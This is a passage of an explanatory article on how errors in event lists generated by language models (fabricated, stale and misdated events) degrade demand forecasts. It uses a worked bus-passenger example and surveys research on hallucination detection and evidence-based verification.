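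      "expected_size": null,
      "status": "unconfirmed",
      "source_address": "(address of the sailing club's page)",
      "supporting_quotation": "The regatta usually takes place in September.",
      "last_checked": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

Every field must be present, but the model can return null where the source gives no value. The status can be "scheduled", "postponed", "cancelled" or "unconfirmed". The search status distinguishes a month without festivals from a failed search.

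The operator's program should fill in the search status, the number of pages, the source address and the time of the last check, because it has a record of which pages it downloaded and when. If the model wrote these fields, it could invent them too. The program should also check that the quotation appears word for word on the page. *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that gives students feedback on their essays, has quotation fields that are required but can be null, and its server discards any quotation that is not in the essay.

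The forecasting formula cannot use a null date, and the program must not silently turn it into a 0. It should add the regatta to a list of events for someone to follow up. Before relying on nulls, the operator should test the model on pages with the dates removed to see whether it leaves the date empty. Most of the open models in Usman's study would probably fill in a date.

The new fields make some errors visible and leave others hidden.

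| Kind of error | What the new fields can expose | What they cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | A missing quotation, or one that is not on the page | A page that advertises an invented event |
| Stale event | A "cancelled" status, or a check made months ago | A cancellation on another page or after the last check |
| Misdated event | A date that differs from the quotation | A wrong date on the page itself |
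| Mislabelled event | A place or size that contradicts the quotation | An error in a field that the quotation does not cover |
| Missed event | A search that failed | An event that a completed search did not find |
| Look-ahead leakage | An announcement date later than the forecast date | A single field, such as attendance, that became public later |

The schema would not have caught the error about the Jurilovca festival if the model had relied on a travel agency's poster, because the record would have had a source address, an exact quotation, a recent check and the status "scheduled".

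## What wrong events do to a forecast

Some wrong records look right in every field, so they reach the predictor. If the date of a festival next year is wrong, extra buses run on the wrong day. The predictor also uses a list of past festivals to estimate how many passengers a festival brings, so a wrong date in that list makes the forecast worse for every festival, including those with correct dates.

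### How false events shrink the estimated effect

Suppose Marlhaven's buses carried 1,000 passengers on each ordinary day of 2026 and 1,400 on each of the 20 festival days, so the true effect of a festival day is 400 extra passengers. The operator kept no record of the festival dates and asks a language model for them. The model lists 14 of the festival days, misses the other six, and wrongly includes six ordinary days.

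A predictor with a single 0-or-1 feature estimates the effect by comparing two averages:

- listed days: (14 × 1,400 + 6 × 1,000) ÷ 20 = 1,280
- unlisted days: (6 × 1,400 + 339 × 1,000) ÷ 345 ≈ 1,007

The difference is about 273, nearly a third less than 400. The six ordinary days lower the average for listed days, and the six missed festivals slightly raise the average for the rest.

The same calculation works for any list. Let X be 1 on a real festival day and 0 on any other day, and let Z be 1 on a listed day and 0 on any other. Ordinary demand is a, and the true effect is b. P(X=1 | Z=1) is the share of listed days that really are festivals, and P(X=1 | Z=0) is the share of unlisted days that are. The formula assumes that the listing errors are unrelated to demand. In other words, listed festivals are no busier on average than missed ones, and wrongly listed ordinary days are no busier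 than other ordinary days. The two averages are then:

- listed days: a + b × P(X=1 | Z=1)
- unlisted days: a + b × P(X=1 | Z=0)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

estimated effect = b × [P(X=1 | Z=1) − P(X=1 | Z=0)]

For Marlhaven, this is 400 × (14/20 − 6/345) = 400 × (0.700 − 0.017), or about 273.

P(X=1 | Z=1) is the list's precision. Because festivals are rare, P(X=1 | Z=0) is close to zero, so the estimated effect is roughly the true effect multiplied by the precision. Recall affects the estimate much less. A list with only five festival days, all correct, gives an estimate of 400 × (1 − 15/360), or about 383. But the forecast for each of the 15 missing festivals is then about 383 passengers too low.

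When there are few past events, each error matters more. Google Cloud's tutorial estimates the effect of the Google I/O conference from four past dates, so one wrong date could remove about a quarter of the predicted spike.

### What happens on each kind of day

The operator now asks the model for the 2027 festivals, and again 14 of the 20 listed days are right. The table shows the forecasts from two predictors that both use this list. One learned the effect of festivals from the model's faulty list of past festivals, and the other learned it from a correct calendar, perhaps the council's old programmes. Brackets show how far each forecast is from the actual number of passengers.

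| Kind of day | Days | Actual passengers | Trained on the model's list | Trained on a clean calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival, listed | 14 | 1,400 | 1,280 (−120) | 1,400 (0) |
| Ordinary day, listed as a festival | 6 | 1,000 | 1,280 (+280) | 1,400 (+400) |
| Festival, missed | 6 | 1,400 | 1,007 (−393) | 1,000 (−400) |
| Ordinary day, not listed | 339 | 1,000 | 1,007 (+7) | 1,000 (0) |

The predictor trained on the clean calendar is right on 353 days and wrong by 400 passengers on the other 12. Its average error is 13 passengers a day, compared with 22 for the predictor trained on the model's list, but its root mean square error is higher, at 73 compared with 67. An operator who would rather have many small errors than a few large ones might therefore prefer the predictor trained on the model's faulty list.

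If a day listed as a festival has a 70% chance of being one, its average demand is 1,000 + 0.7 × 400 = 1,280 passengers, which is what the predictor forecasts. The smaller effect of 280 accounts for false events, but it underestimates the 400 passengers that a real festival adds.

The hedge fails when the two lists differ in quality. Suppose the operator phones every organiser and corrects the 2027 list but not the faulty list of past festivals. The forecast for every festival is then 1,280, which is 120 too low. Someone who knows the precision of the old list can adjust the estimate statistically.

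The opposite mismatch is probably more common, because a language model is likely to know past festivals better than next year's. The predictor then learns an effect close to 400 and applies it in full to every false event. If the training calendar is clean and next year's calendar lists 20 days, ten or more wrong dates give a higher root mean square error than using no events and forecasting 1,022 passengers every day.

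### One wrong date, two wrong days

If the language model dates the Herring Fair 19 June instead of 12 June, the predictor trained on the clean calendar forecasts 400 too few passengers on the 12th and 400 too many on the 19th. A fabricated or missed event causes an error on only one day, so six misdated festivals cause as much error as six fabricated and six missed ones together.

If a stale event was cancelled, the forecast is wrong only on the original date. If it was postponed, as the football match was, the forecast is too high on the old date and too low on the new one.

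The harm from a wrong date also depends on the period the forecast covers. Moving the fair by a week does not change the forecast for June as a whole, so someone ordering fuel by the month would not notice the error, but passengers waiting at the Old Harbour on the 12th would.

A mislabelled event can do more damage than any of these. A 0-or-1 feature doesn't include the fair's size, but another predictor might add 0.16 passengers for each expected visitor, which comes to the usual 400 extra passengers for a fair of 2,500. If the fair is recorded as 25,000, that predictor adds 4,000 passengers and the total forecast is 5,000.

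### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula assumes that listing errors are unrelated to demand, which is often untrue. A language model has probably read more about large festivals than small ones, so it is more likely to list them. Suppose the 14 festivals it lists correctly bring 450 extra passengers each, and the six it misses bring about 283. The average is unchanged at 400, but the estimated effect rises from 273 to about 310. That is still too low for the large festivals and slightly too high for the small ones.

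False events can also fall on busy days. A model that guesses dates will tend to choose summer Saturdays, when Marlhaven might carry 1,100 passengers even without a festival. If all six false events fall on such days, the estimated effect rises to about 300, because the predictor attributes some of the Saturday traffic to festivals. Giving the predictor the weekday and season as well should remove most of this error.

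False announcements can create demand, as they did in Jurilovca, so traffic may rise when a listed event is false, though less than it would for a real one.

### Experiments with wrong context

Published experiments mostly corrupt the text that accompanies a time series, rather than a 0-or-1 feature, and they usually report the average error over all periods. They still show whether wrong information about the world makes forecasts less accurate.

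The broadest test is part of MUSE-Bench, a set of 14 datasets from fields such as retail, energy and transport that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Numerical Time Series*. They ran four forecasting models without context, then with correct context that included events, holidays and news, and finally with every context record corrupted. To corrupt the records, they gave about half of them unrelated text and moved the rest to the wrong time. In the table, a score of 1 means the same error as simply repeating the previous season's values, and lower scores are better.

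| Model | No context | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoT | 0.949 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
| GPT4MTS | 1.081 | 0.973 | 1.075 |
| TESS | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| TaTS | 0.955 | 0.942 | 0.957 |

Wrong context removed 82% of the benefit for VoT and 95% for GPT4MTS. The other two models gained so little from correct context that their results are hard to interpret. TESS did better with random noise added to its internal representation of the text (0.942) than without the noise. The test mixes wrong times with unrelated text, so it cannot show which did more harm.

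More surprisingly, three of the four models did slightly better with entirely wrong context than with none. Under the formula, if a list is unrelated to the real festivals, listed and unlisted days are equally likely to be festivals, so the estimated effect is zero and the list doesn't change the forecast. This would explain the result if the models had also trained on the wrong context, but Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether they did.

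For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*, Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026) trained some of their forecasting models on wrong text. The models predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., for two days at a time. The researchers used two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, left its weights unchanged, and trained small additional layers to convert the rental figures into a form it could process. Some versions also received a calendar text with the dates, weekdays and hours of each period. In one version, the researchers shuffled these texts at random, so a Monday morning might be paired with the description of a Saturday evening.

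The larger model, with 7 billion weights, had a mean squared error of 0.433 without text and 0.356 with the correct calendar text, a fall of 18%. With shuffled text, the error was 0.424, which is 19% higher than with correct text but no higher than without text. The model had apparently learned to ignore unhelpful descriptions. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion weights, gained little from the correct text and lost little from the shuffled text. Each version had only one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones probably are not.

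The thesis therefore shows what happens when a predictor can learn that its information is bad. It does not test a predictor that learned from correct dates and then receives wrong ones, which is the case that produces errors of 400 in the Marlhaven calculation.

### Why some tests find little damage

VoT, one of the models in MUSE-Bench, appears more robust in the paper that introduced it, *Unlocking the Value of Text* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It combines a forecast made from numbers with one made by a language model that reads reports. When the researchers added noise to 20% of the text, the mean squared error rose by 2% for a drought index and by 9% for American unemployment.

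Wang and colleagues describe the decline as not substantial and write that VoT still outperforms versions that use only one of the two forecasts. On the unemployment data, however, corrupting a fifth of the text raised the average absolute error by 23%, from 0.389 to 0.480. The squared error reached 0.876, and the article reports 0.841 to 0.876 for VoT without its text-reading part, so reading the text no longer helped.

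Removing text increased forecast error about as much as corrupting it. Hiding 20% of the text raised the squared error by 3% for drought and 6% for unemployment. Replacing all of it with random text raised the error by about 15% for unemployment and 38% for petrol prices.

The results differ partly because the tests corrupted different amounts of text. VoT's noise test left at least 80% of the text intact, while MUSE-Bench and the Chalmers thesis left no text in the right place.

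The harm also depends on how much the forecast relies on the text. Monthly drought and unemployment figures change slowly, so recent values are already a good guide to the next ones. Ge, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *EVENTTSF* that removing correct event descriptions raised one measure of error by 10.7% on weather data from New York. But on a traffic dataset with long news articles, their system did worse than several models that use no text, which they attribute to the articles containing little relevant information. Corrupting such articles can't do much harm to a predictor that has learned to make little use of them. The text matters more for Marlhaven's festivals, because nothing in the previous week's passenger numbers indicates that 12 June will be busy.

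The effect on a forecast also depends on the type of corruption. In *PA-RNet*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) designed a forecasting model to withstand unreliable text and tested it with corruptions such as shuffled words, irrelevant phrases, truncated passages and antonyms. Their proof that the design can reduce errors assumes that disturbances average out to zero. A fabricated festival violates this assumption because it always pushes the forecast up. It also comes as a well-formed record, without the oddities that might mark a garbled sentence as unreliable.

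An average error over a whole year also hides the errors on the days that matter. The Marlhaven predictor trained on the model's list has an average error of 22 passengers, about 2% of ordinary demand, but its forecast is 393 passengers too low on each missed festival. An overall figure would hide a similar contrast in VoT's results. Wang and colleagues divided the petrol price data by eye into sudden shifts and calm periods. The combined forecast had an 18% lower squared error than the forecast from numbers alone during the shifts, but a 19% higher one in calm periods.

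### Do language models notice wrong dates?

A language model that writes the forecast itself could in principle reject a date that makes no sense. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Put the World Back*. They gave models six to eight news summaries, a series of scores for conflict and cooperation, and a list of event times in random order, and asked them to choose the correct order of events from four options.

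GLM-5.3-Flash was right 52% of the time with the correct timestamps. Attaching real dates to the wrong events lowered its accuracy to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It detected a problem in only about a third of the runs. In most of the others, it reasoned much as before, often by recalling when a story had happened and matching that to one of the listed times.

In a second task, the model had to fill in the missing play in a basketball game. Wrong times lowered its accuracy from 97% to 87%, and it detected the mismatch in only 1% of runs, even less often than in the first task. Removing the times lowered accuracy only to 95%, so in this task wrong times reduced accuracy more than missing times did.

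Neither task is a forecast, and 160 questions about news events are a small sample. But those events were public, and the model could partly recall them. It would be less likely to detect a wrong date for the Herring Fair, which may not appear in its training data.

### True events that make a forecast worse

A correct record can also make a forecast worse. *World2TS* includes an electricity forecast with a record of a real storm that had cut power, and the record had passed human review. Without the record, a language model continued the recent daily pattern of demand. When given the record, it assumed that the power cuts would keep reducing demand, and its average error rose by 93.1%. The model did this despite instructions to treat past events mainly as explanations of changes already visible in the data, and to revise the forecast only if the data pointed to a lasting effect.

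In another case from the same study, a true record that an American health agency had switched from daily to weekly reporting cut the error by 96.7%. The switch explained why the series was near zero on most days and jumped on Fridays. Context reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons overall, so the storm was an exception. But all the events in these tests took place before the forecast began, so the results provide little evidence about future festivals.

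The Marlhaven operator could make a mistake like the one with the storm by counting a festival twice. Suppose it starts its forecast for 12 June 2027 from the number of passengers on the second Saturday of June 2026, which was also the day of the fair. That number, 1,400, already includes the festival effect. Adding the effect again gives 1,800, which is 400 too high, even though the event, its date and its effect are all correct.

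Language models also revise forecasts that need no revision. In MUSE-Bench, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.6 adjust the output of Chronos2, a strong numerical forecasting model, using context available at the time. The error fell by 6% on a set of share prices but rose by 10% on a transport dataset and 12% on retail data. Better event records might not have helped, since the fault may lie in how Qwen3.6 turns an event into a number.

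### When past tests look too good

Wrong events usually make a forecast worse, and a fair test on past data will show it. Look-ahead leakage instead improves the test results without improving the forecasts that the operator will use.

Suppose that in December 2026 the operator tests two sources on that year's festivals. The council's calendar, saved before the year began, leads to wrong forecasts on eight days. A language model with web search, which now reads reports and photographs of the festivals, lists all 20 correctly and leads to no wrong forecasts, so the operator chooses it.

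For 2027, the model has no such reports. If only 14 of its 20 dates are right, the forecast will be wrong on 12 days, four more than it was with the calendar. The test compared what the council knew in advance with information available online afterwards, so it led the operator to choose the worse source.

Leakage can also affect a single field. Suppose rain cuts attendance at the Herring Fair from an expected 2,500 to 1,000, so the fair brings 160 extra bus passengers instead of 400. If the test uses the attendance published after the fair, the predictor that adds 0.16 passengers per visitor forecasts the total of 1,160 exactly. A real forecast would have used the expected attendance and been 240 too high, so the test overstates the predictor's accuracy.

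Planners know many dates in advance, so hiding every future event from the test would put the forecasting model at an unfair disadvantage. MUSE-Bench therefore records when information about an event became available as well as when the event took place. In one example, news of a sales campaign appeared on 2 March and the campaign ran from 16 to 26 March. A test forecast dated 10 March may use this news, but one dated 1 March may not.

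This rule controls the records but not the language model's training data. Wang and colleagues report no leakage in VoT because the past examples it looks up all come from before the test period. But the language model that makes the text-based forecast may have been trained on text about unemployment in that period. The Chalmers test has a similar weakness. Its calendar texts give full dates from 2012, long before the release of Qwen2.5, so some of the benefit could come from training data about those days.

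Fabricated events are especially easy to miss when a model is tested on a past year, because it lists that year's events with hindsight. In December 2025, a model could have mistaken a blogger's mention of a lantern parade the following October for a real plan and added it to the list. By December 2026, there are no photographs or reports of it, so a model searching the web is more likely to leave it out. The test on 2026 then shows no false events, even though the list for 2027 may contain several.

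## Checks that need no outside source

Phone calls are slow and web pages can be false, so the Marlhaven operator should first look for errors that can be found without either. Two fields of a record may contradict each other. A model may give a different date when asked again, or its answer may differ from a second model's. Someone who runs a model on their own computers can also examine the numbers inside it as it writes. These checks can show that a record is doubtful, but not that an event is real.

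### Rules that compare fields

Besides rejecting impossible dates, a program can check whether each date matches its weekday, if the operator asks the model for both. For example, a model that reuses the Herring Fair's 2025 date may write "Saturday 14 June 2027", but that date is a Monday. If the weekday is right and the wrong date is equally likely to fall on any day of the week, this check catches six out of seven wrong dates. It would miss a wrong date of 19 June, which is also a Saturday. It also fails if the model works out the weekday from the wrong date and writes "Monday". To cover that case, the program can flag any festival dated to an ordinary working day for a person to check.

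Other rules reject an event that ends before it starts, falls outside the requested year, or has an announcement date on or after its opening day. These rules would catch a model's output that gives the fair's occurrence date as its announcement date, or the reverse.

A program can also look for clashes between records. If one record places a concert in the town hall at 7 p.m. on 9 October and another places a craft fair there at the same time, at least one is probably wrong, although this check cannot identify which. The two records could also describe one event under different names.

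Rules take almost no computation to apply and give the same result every time. But an invented event can satisfy all of them, as the Lantern Parade on Saturday 30 October 2027 does.

### Asking the same model again

A model that has learned the date of the Herring Fair will probably repeat it, while a model that is guessing may give several dates. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares a reply with other replies to the same request. Semantic entropy, from the same year, sorts the replies into groups by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) describe the procedure in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. For the date of the fair, it would work like this:

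1. Ask for the date ten times, using a setting that lets the model's answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "12 June 2027" and "the second Saturday in June" count as the same answer.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by ten to get the group's share, p.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where Σ means adding up the groups.

If six of ten answers give 12 June, three give 19 June and one gives 14 June, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). The entropy would be about 2.30 nats if all ten answers were different and 0 if they were identical, even if all ten were wrong.

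The original method groups two replies together if a language model judges that each implies the other. Pesaranghader and Li group replies by their embeddings, but "12 June" and "19 June" are so similar as text that they could end up in the same group. For dates, it is safer to have a program convert every answer to the standard format and compare the results. Names still need to be grouped by meaning, since "Marlhaven Seafood Weekend" may be the Herring Fair.

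Each question should also cover only one fact. If the operator compares whole lists, a change in one festival's date makes the entire answer look uncertain.

False claims also tend to follow one another in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports tests of four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, in which a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false when the claim before it was false. The ratio rose with model size, although the larger models made fewer false claims overall. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, so it was less useful for detecting the later ones. The tests used long prose answers, but a list of 20 festivals could have the same problem, so the operator should ask about each festival in a new conversation.

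Repeating the request for the whole list can still help find missed events. If a model includes the regatta in 60% of its lists, independently each time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five lists will include it. The combined list will probably also contain more invented events than a single list.

### How well repeated sampling works

Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 50%. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet*. They generated five extra answers per question for the methods that needed them. The table shows average AUROC, in percent, for question answering.

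| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, looking for contradictions | 73.7 | 62.9 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Probability of the words in one answer | 76.0 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA, which reads internal activations | 81.0 | 74.0 |

Semantic entropy did worst, even though it requires generating extra answers. The probabilities the model gave to the words of a single answer worked better, though not every commercial service reveals them. *BEACON* (2026) also reports weak results, with an AUROC of 59.5% for semantic entropy and 57.9% for the best method modelled on SelfCheckGPT. Its own detector, which combines 31 signals, reached 82.5% in its best run.

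*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found that semantic entropy reached 91% on trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 72% on long answers. A question about one festival's date resembles trivia, so repeated sampling may work better for it than the table suggests.

Even then, semantic entropy misses any error that the model repeats. For example, a model that has learned only the fair's 2026 date might give 13 June every time, with an entropy of 0. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined wrong answers from four models and asked each question another 15 times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92% for errors that varied, but 36% to 54% for errors that were the same every time. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than small models, but about as many repeated errors or slightly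 more. As models improve, this method may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

### Votes in an internet traffic prototype

Langlet and colleagues built a system to anticipate surges in internet traffic. A version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights reads each Reddit discussion and extracts a headline, date and time for every upcoming event. A smaller version then generates three answers for each of the other fields describing the event.

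The program takes the median across runs for numbers such as audience size, and for a score from 0 to 10 of how likely the event is to happen as described. For the category, it takes the most common answer. It keeps a streaming platform or sports team only if it appears in at least two runs. If there is no consensus, the program repeats the runs.

Taking the median of several runs protects well against one wild answer. If three runs put attendance at the Herring Fair at 2,500, 2,500 and 25,000, the median is 2,500, while the average is 10,000. The median does not help if two of the runs make the same mistake.

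The system keeps the date and time that the larger model first extracted, without a vote, although a forecast depends on them more than on any other field. Later steps are unlikely to reveal a wrong date. The system merges similar events only if they have the same date, so if one discussion gives the wrong day for a match, the system records the match as two events. A postponed match could also appear twice, and one of the surges that Langlet and colleagues illustrate came from two football matches postponed at the last minute after the Pope's death in April 2025.

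To test the prototype, the researchers identified the causes of 29 society-driven traffic surges from March to July 2025 and looked for them among the events it had extracted. Its recall ranged from 56% to 92%, depending on which content delivery network carried the traffic. The researchers did not check how many of the approximately 10,000 extracted events were false, or whether the votes made the records more accurate. The prototype did not yet use the events to forecast traffic volume.

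Langlet and colleagues suggest comparing events with the traffic that follows, and giving less weight to sources whose events repeatedly have no effect. The Marlhaven operator could check past festivals in a similar way. If a day listed as a festival in 2026 had only 1,000 passengers, the record is worth rechecking. But the operator should not delete every quiet festival day, because some of those festivals may have been real but rained off, and removing them would make the estimated effect of a festival too large.

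### Asking different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

Liu (2026) makes a broader case for agreement between models in *LLMs as a Jury*. One model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its most common answer was right for 36.7% of the problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four different models was right for 56.7%, the highest accuracy possible when choosing from those solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the panel raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

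Models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

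This does not contradict the 9.6% figure. Tan and colleagues counted every question that Qwen consistently got wrong, including those that Llama got right, and the models could write any answer. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Festival dates resemble multiple choice, because a model that guesses will probably pick one of a few summer Saturdays.

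Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide to independence. They used a compression program to measure how much text structure the replies of each pair of 38 models had in common, then tested the models on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently may reduce shared errors but does not remove them.

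Questions about the future are closer to what the operator needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But some correlation is unavoidable. If a council unexpectedly cancels a festival, every forecaster who expected it to go ahead is wrong in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently.

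### When agreement is evidence of truth

Liu gives a formula for the chance that every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect:

chance = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k ÷ k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) ÷ (k + 1)] × …

Each of the M models has one bracket. The quantity a is the models' average accuracy, and k is 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The quantity s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give.

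Suppose three models each date the Herring Fair correctly 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Then k is 3, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.9/3 × 1.9/4 × 2.9/5, or about 8.3%. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. Under Liu's assumptions, the chance that all three are right is about 44%.

If wrong answers are scattered over many dates and s is 0.2, all three models give the same wrong date only 0.07% of the time, and a date they agree on is almost certainly right. If s is 0.9, they give the same wrong date 6% of the time, and about 12% of the dates they agree on are wrong. The models are equally accurate in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from accuracy alone how far to trust their agreement.

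In Liu's tests, the whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer in two sets of competition mathematics problems. It agreed on a wrong answer for 3% of the science questions and 14.3% of the questions in a broad knowledge test, where most questions had ten options.

If models read the same wrong page, s can be close to 1. Three models with web search could have read a travel agency's poster for the Jurilovca festival and given its false date. Their agreement would have shown only that they had read the poster correctly. The operator should compare the source addresses behind the answers and treat three records from one page as one piece of evidence. Models that answer from memory may also have learned from the same page, but they give no address to compare.

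### Reading a model's internal activations

A probe is a small program that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, to estimate whether an answer is wrong. The operator can use one only with an open model, because commercial services do not normally reveal activations.

To train their probes, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which names, dates and other details in long answers had support. Once trained, the probes need no outside source. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. It found about 70% of the unsupported details and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, in a list of 14 real festivals and six fabricated ones, it would flag about four of the fabricated festivals and one or two of the real ones.

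Obeso and colleagues warn that their probes are less suited to errors in which every name and date is real but the combination is wrong, such as a misdated festival. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They blocked the flow of information from a question's subject to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the answer drew on something the model associated with the subject.

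A language model may give a wrong answer based on a learned association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has often seen his name alongside the city's. With Llama 3 8B, probes had an AUROC of only 58% to 69% for wrong answers of this kind, compared with 91% to 93% for wrong answers without such an association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, true or false. A probe is therefore more likely to catch an invented Lantern Parade than a real fair listed with last year's date.

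In the same study, 94% of answers about the least-known subjects were wrong and lacked a strong association, and only 5% were right. This suggests that a probe could catch many errors about obscure festivals but might also leave the operator with very few events.

Detecting outdated answers seems to require a probe trained for that purpose. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 1,342 facts that change over time, such as who holds a position. Probes trained to recognise outdated answers had an AUROC of 83% to 95%, while measures of correctness and uncertainty did little better than chance. The study does not cover cancelled festivals.

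Researchers disagree about how well probes work on new material. Obeso and colleagues' probes did almost as well on medical answers, which were not in their training data, as on the original type of question. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found results close to chance when probes were used on other datasets, even similar ones. None of these studies tested event lists, so the operator would have to try a probe on past festivals before relying on it.

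### Which errors get through

The checks leave different gaps for each kind of error.

| Kind of error | What can raise suspicion | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | Varying answers, disagreement between models, or a probe | An invention that several models repeat or find on the same page |
| Stale event | A probe trained on outdated facts | A recent cancellation that none of the models has read about |
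| Misdated event | A weekday that does not match, or varying dates | The same wrong date every time, on a plausible weekday |
| Mislabelled event | Fields that conflict, or one run with a very different size | A plausible size or category that most runs get wrong |
| Missed event | Extra events in repeated lists or other models' lists | An event that no model has learned or found |
| Look-ahead leakage | An announcement date later than the forecast date | Later information that the models have already learned |

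Stale events are the hardest to catch without an outside source. If the council cancels the 12 June Herring Fair in March 2027, models whose training data includes the original programme but not the cancellation will all still list the fair for 12 June, however often the operator asks.

The checks also flag some real events as doubtful, especially small festivals. If a model's training data mention a real regatta only once, the model may include it in three lists out of ten and give a different date each time. Deleting every event on which the answers differ would remove many of the local events that the forecast needs. It is better to keep the doubtful events and phone their organisers first.

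## Checking each event against evidence

Checking whether an event is real requires evidence from outside the models, because a model may give a different date each time for a real regatta, and several models may agree on a parade that doesn't exist. Programs can do much of this checking by fetching a page for each claim in an event record and testing whether the page supports it. They catch many errors, but they also reject some real events and can approve a festival that the organiser later cancels.

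### One record, several claims

The Herring Fair's record claims that the fair exists, that it is on 12 June 2027, that it is at the Old Harbour and that 2,500 people will come. A page may support only some of these claims, so a verifier (the model or program that does the checking) handles them one at a time:

1. Split the record into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Find a page for each claim, starting with the organiser's own.
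3. Copy the sentence that supports the claim, and have an ordinary program confirm that the page contains it.
4. Compare the dates, including the year and the day the page first appeared.
5. Accept the claim, correct it or reject it.

Suppose the Marlhaven operator checks three records this way in January 2027.

| Claim | Sentence on the page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Herring Fair is on 12 June 2027 | "Herring Fair, Old Harbour, Saturday 12 June 2027" (council programme) | Accept |
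| The fair expects 2,500 visitors | None | Leave the size empty |
| The regatta is on 12 September 2027 | "The 2027 regatta is on 18 September" (sailing club) | Correct the date |
| There is a Lantern Parade on 30 October 2027 | "Marlhaven should have a lantern parade in late October" (blog) | Reject |

The blog contains the sentence about the parade, but the sentence expresses a wish. A simple program can confirm that the sentence is there, but a language model or a person has to judge whether it supports the claim.

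The method comes from research on long answers written by language models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts how FActScore (2023) split biographies into single facts and SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other subjects. VeriScore then checked only claims that evidence can settle. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a faster successor, FaStFact, which skips some searches when its confidence is high and reads longer parts of each document. FIRE, one of the verifiers compared in *DeepFact* (2026), keeps searching until its confidence in a verdict is high. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group the claims, choose the searches, reuse evidence and give the verdicts. Event records need fewer of these steps than long answers do, because their fields already separate most of the claims.

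### Three cotton events in TimesX

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* presents TimesX, a test collection that applies the method to forecasting. TimesX contains 190 series, such as weekly Google searches for music festivals and daily commodity prices, with real events attached to them. Language models fill four roles in building the list of events.

The hypothesizer looks for peaks in a series, then searches the web for events that might explain them. It stops when at least 90% of the peaks have a candidate event, or after three rounds. Each candidate should have a source URL, an announcement date and an occurrence date, but the model can enter null for a date it cannot find.

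The verifier downloads the source and checks whether it is an article, an error page or a login page. It then splits the event into single facts and marks each one as confirmed, anticipated, speculative or not found, with a supporting quotation if there is one. It is instructed to use the page's original publication date, not any "last updated" date.

If details are missing, the enricher searches for more pages. The synthesizer, a model that reasons before it answers, then compares all the evidence, settles the dates and discards events that remain in doubt.

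A published log records the system's search for events that affected the price of cotton from January to March 2024. The hypothesizer found ten peaks and proposed 14 events, three of which are described in detail in the log.

The first was a monthly crop report from the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA). The verifier opened an article on a cotton growers' website, found that it matched the claim, and needed no further search. The system accepted the event.

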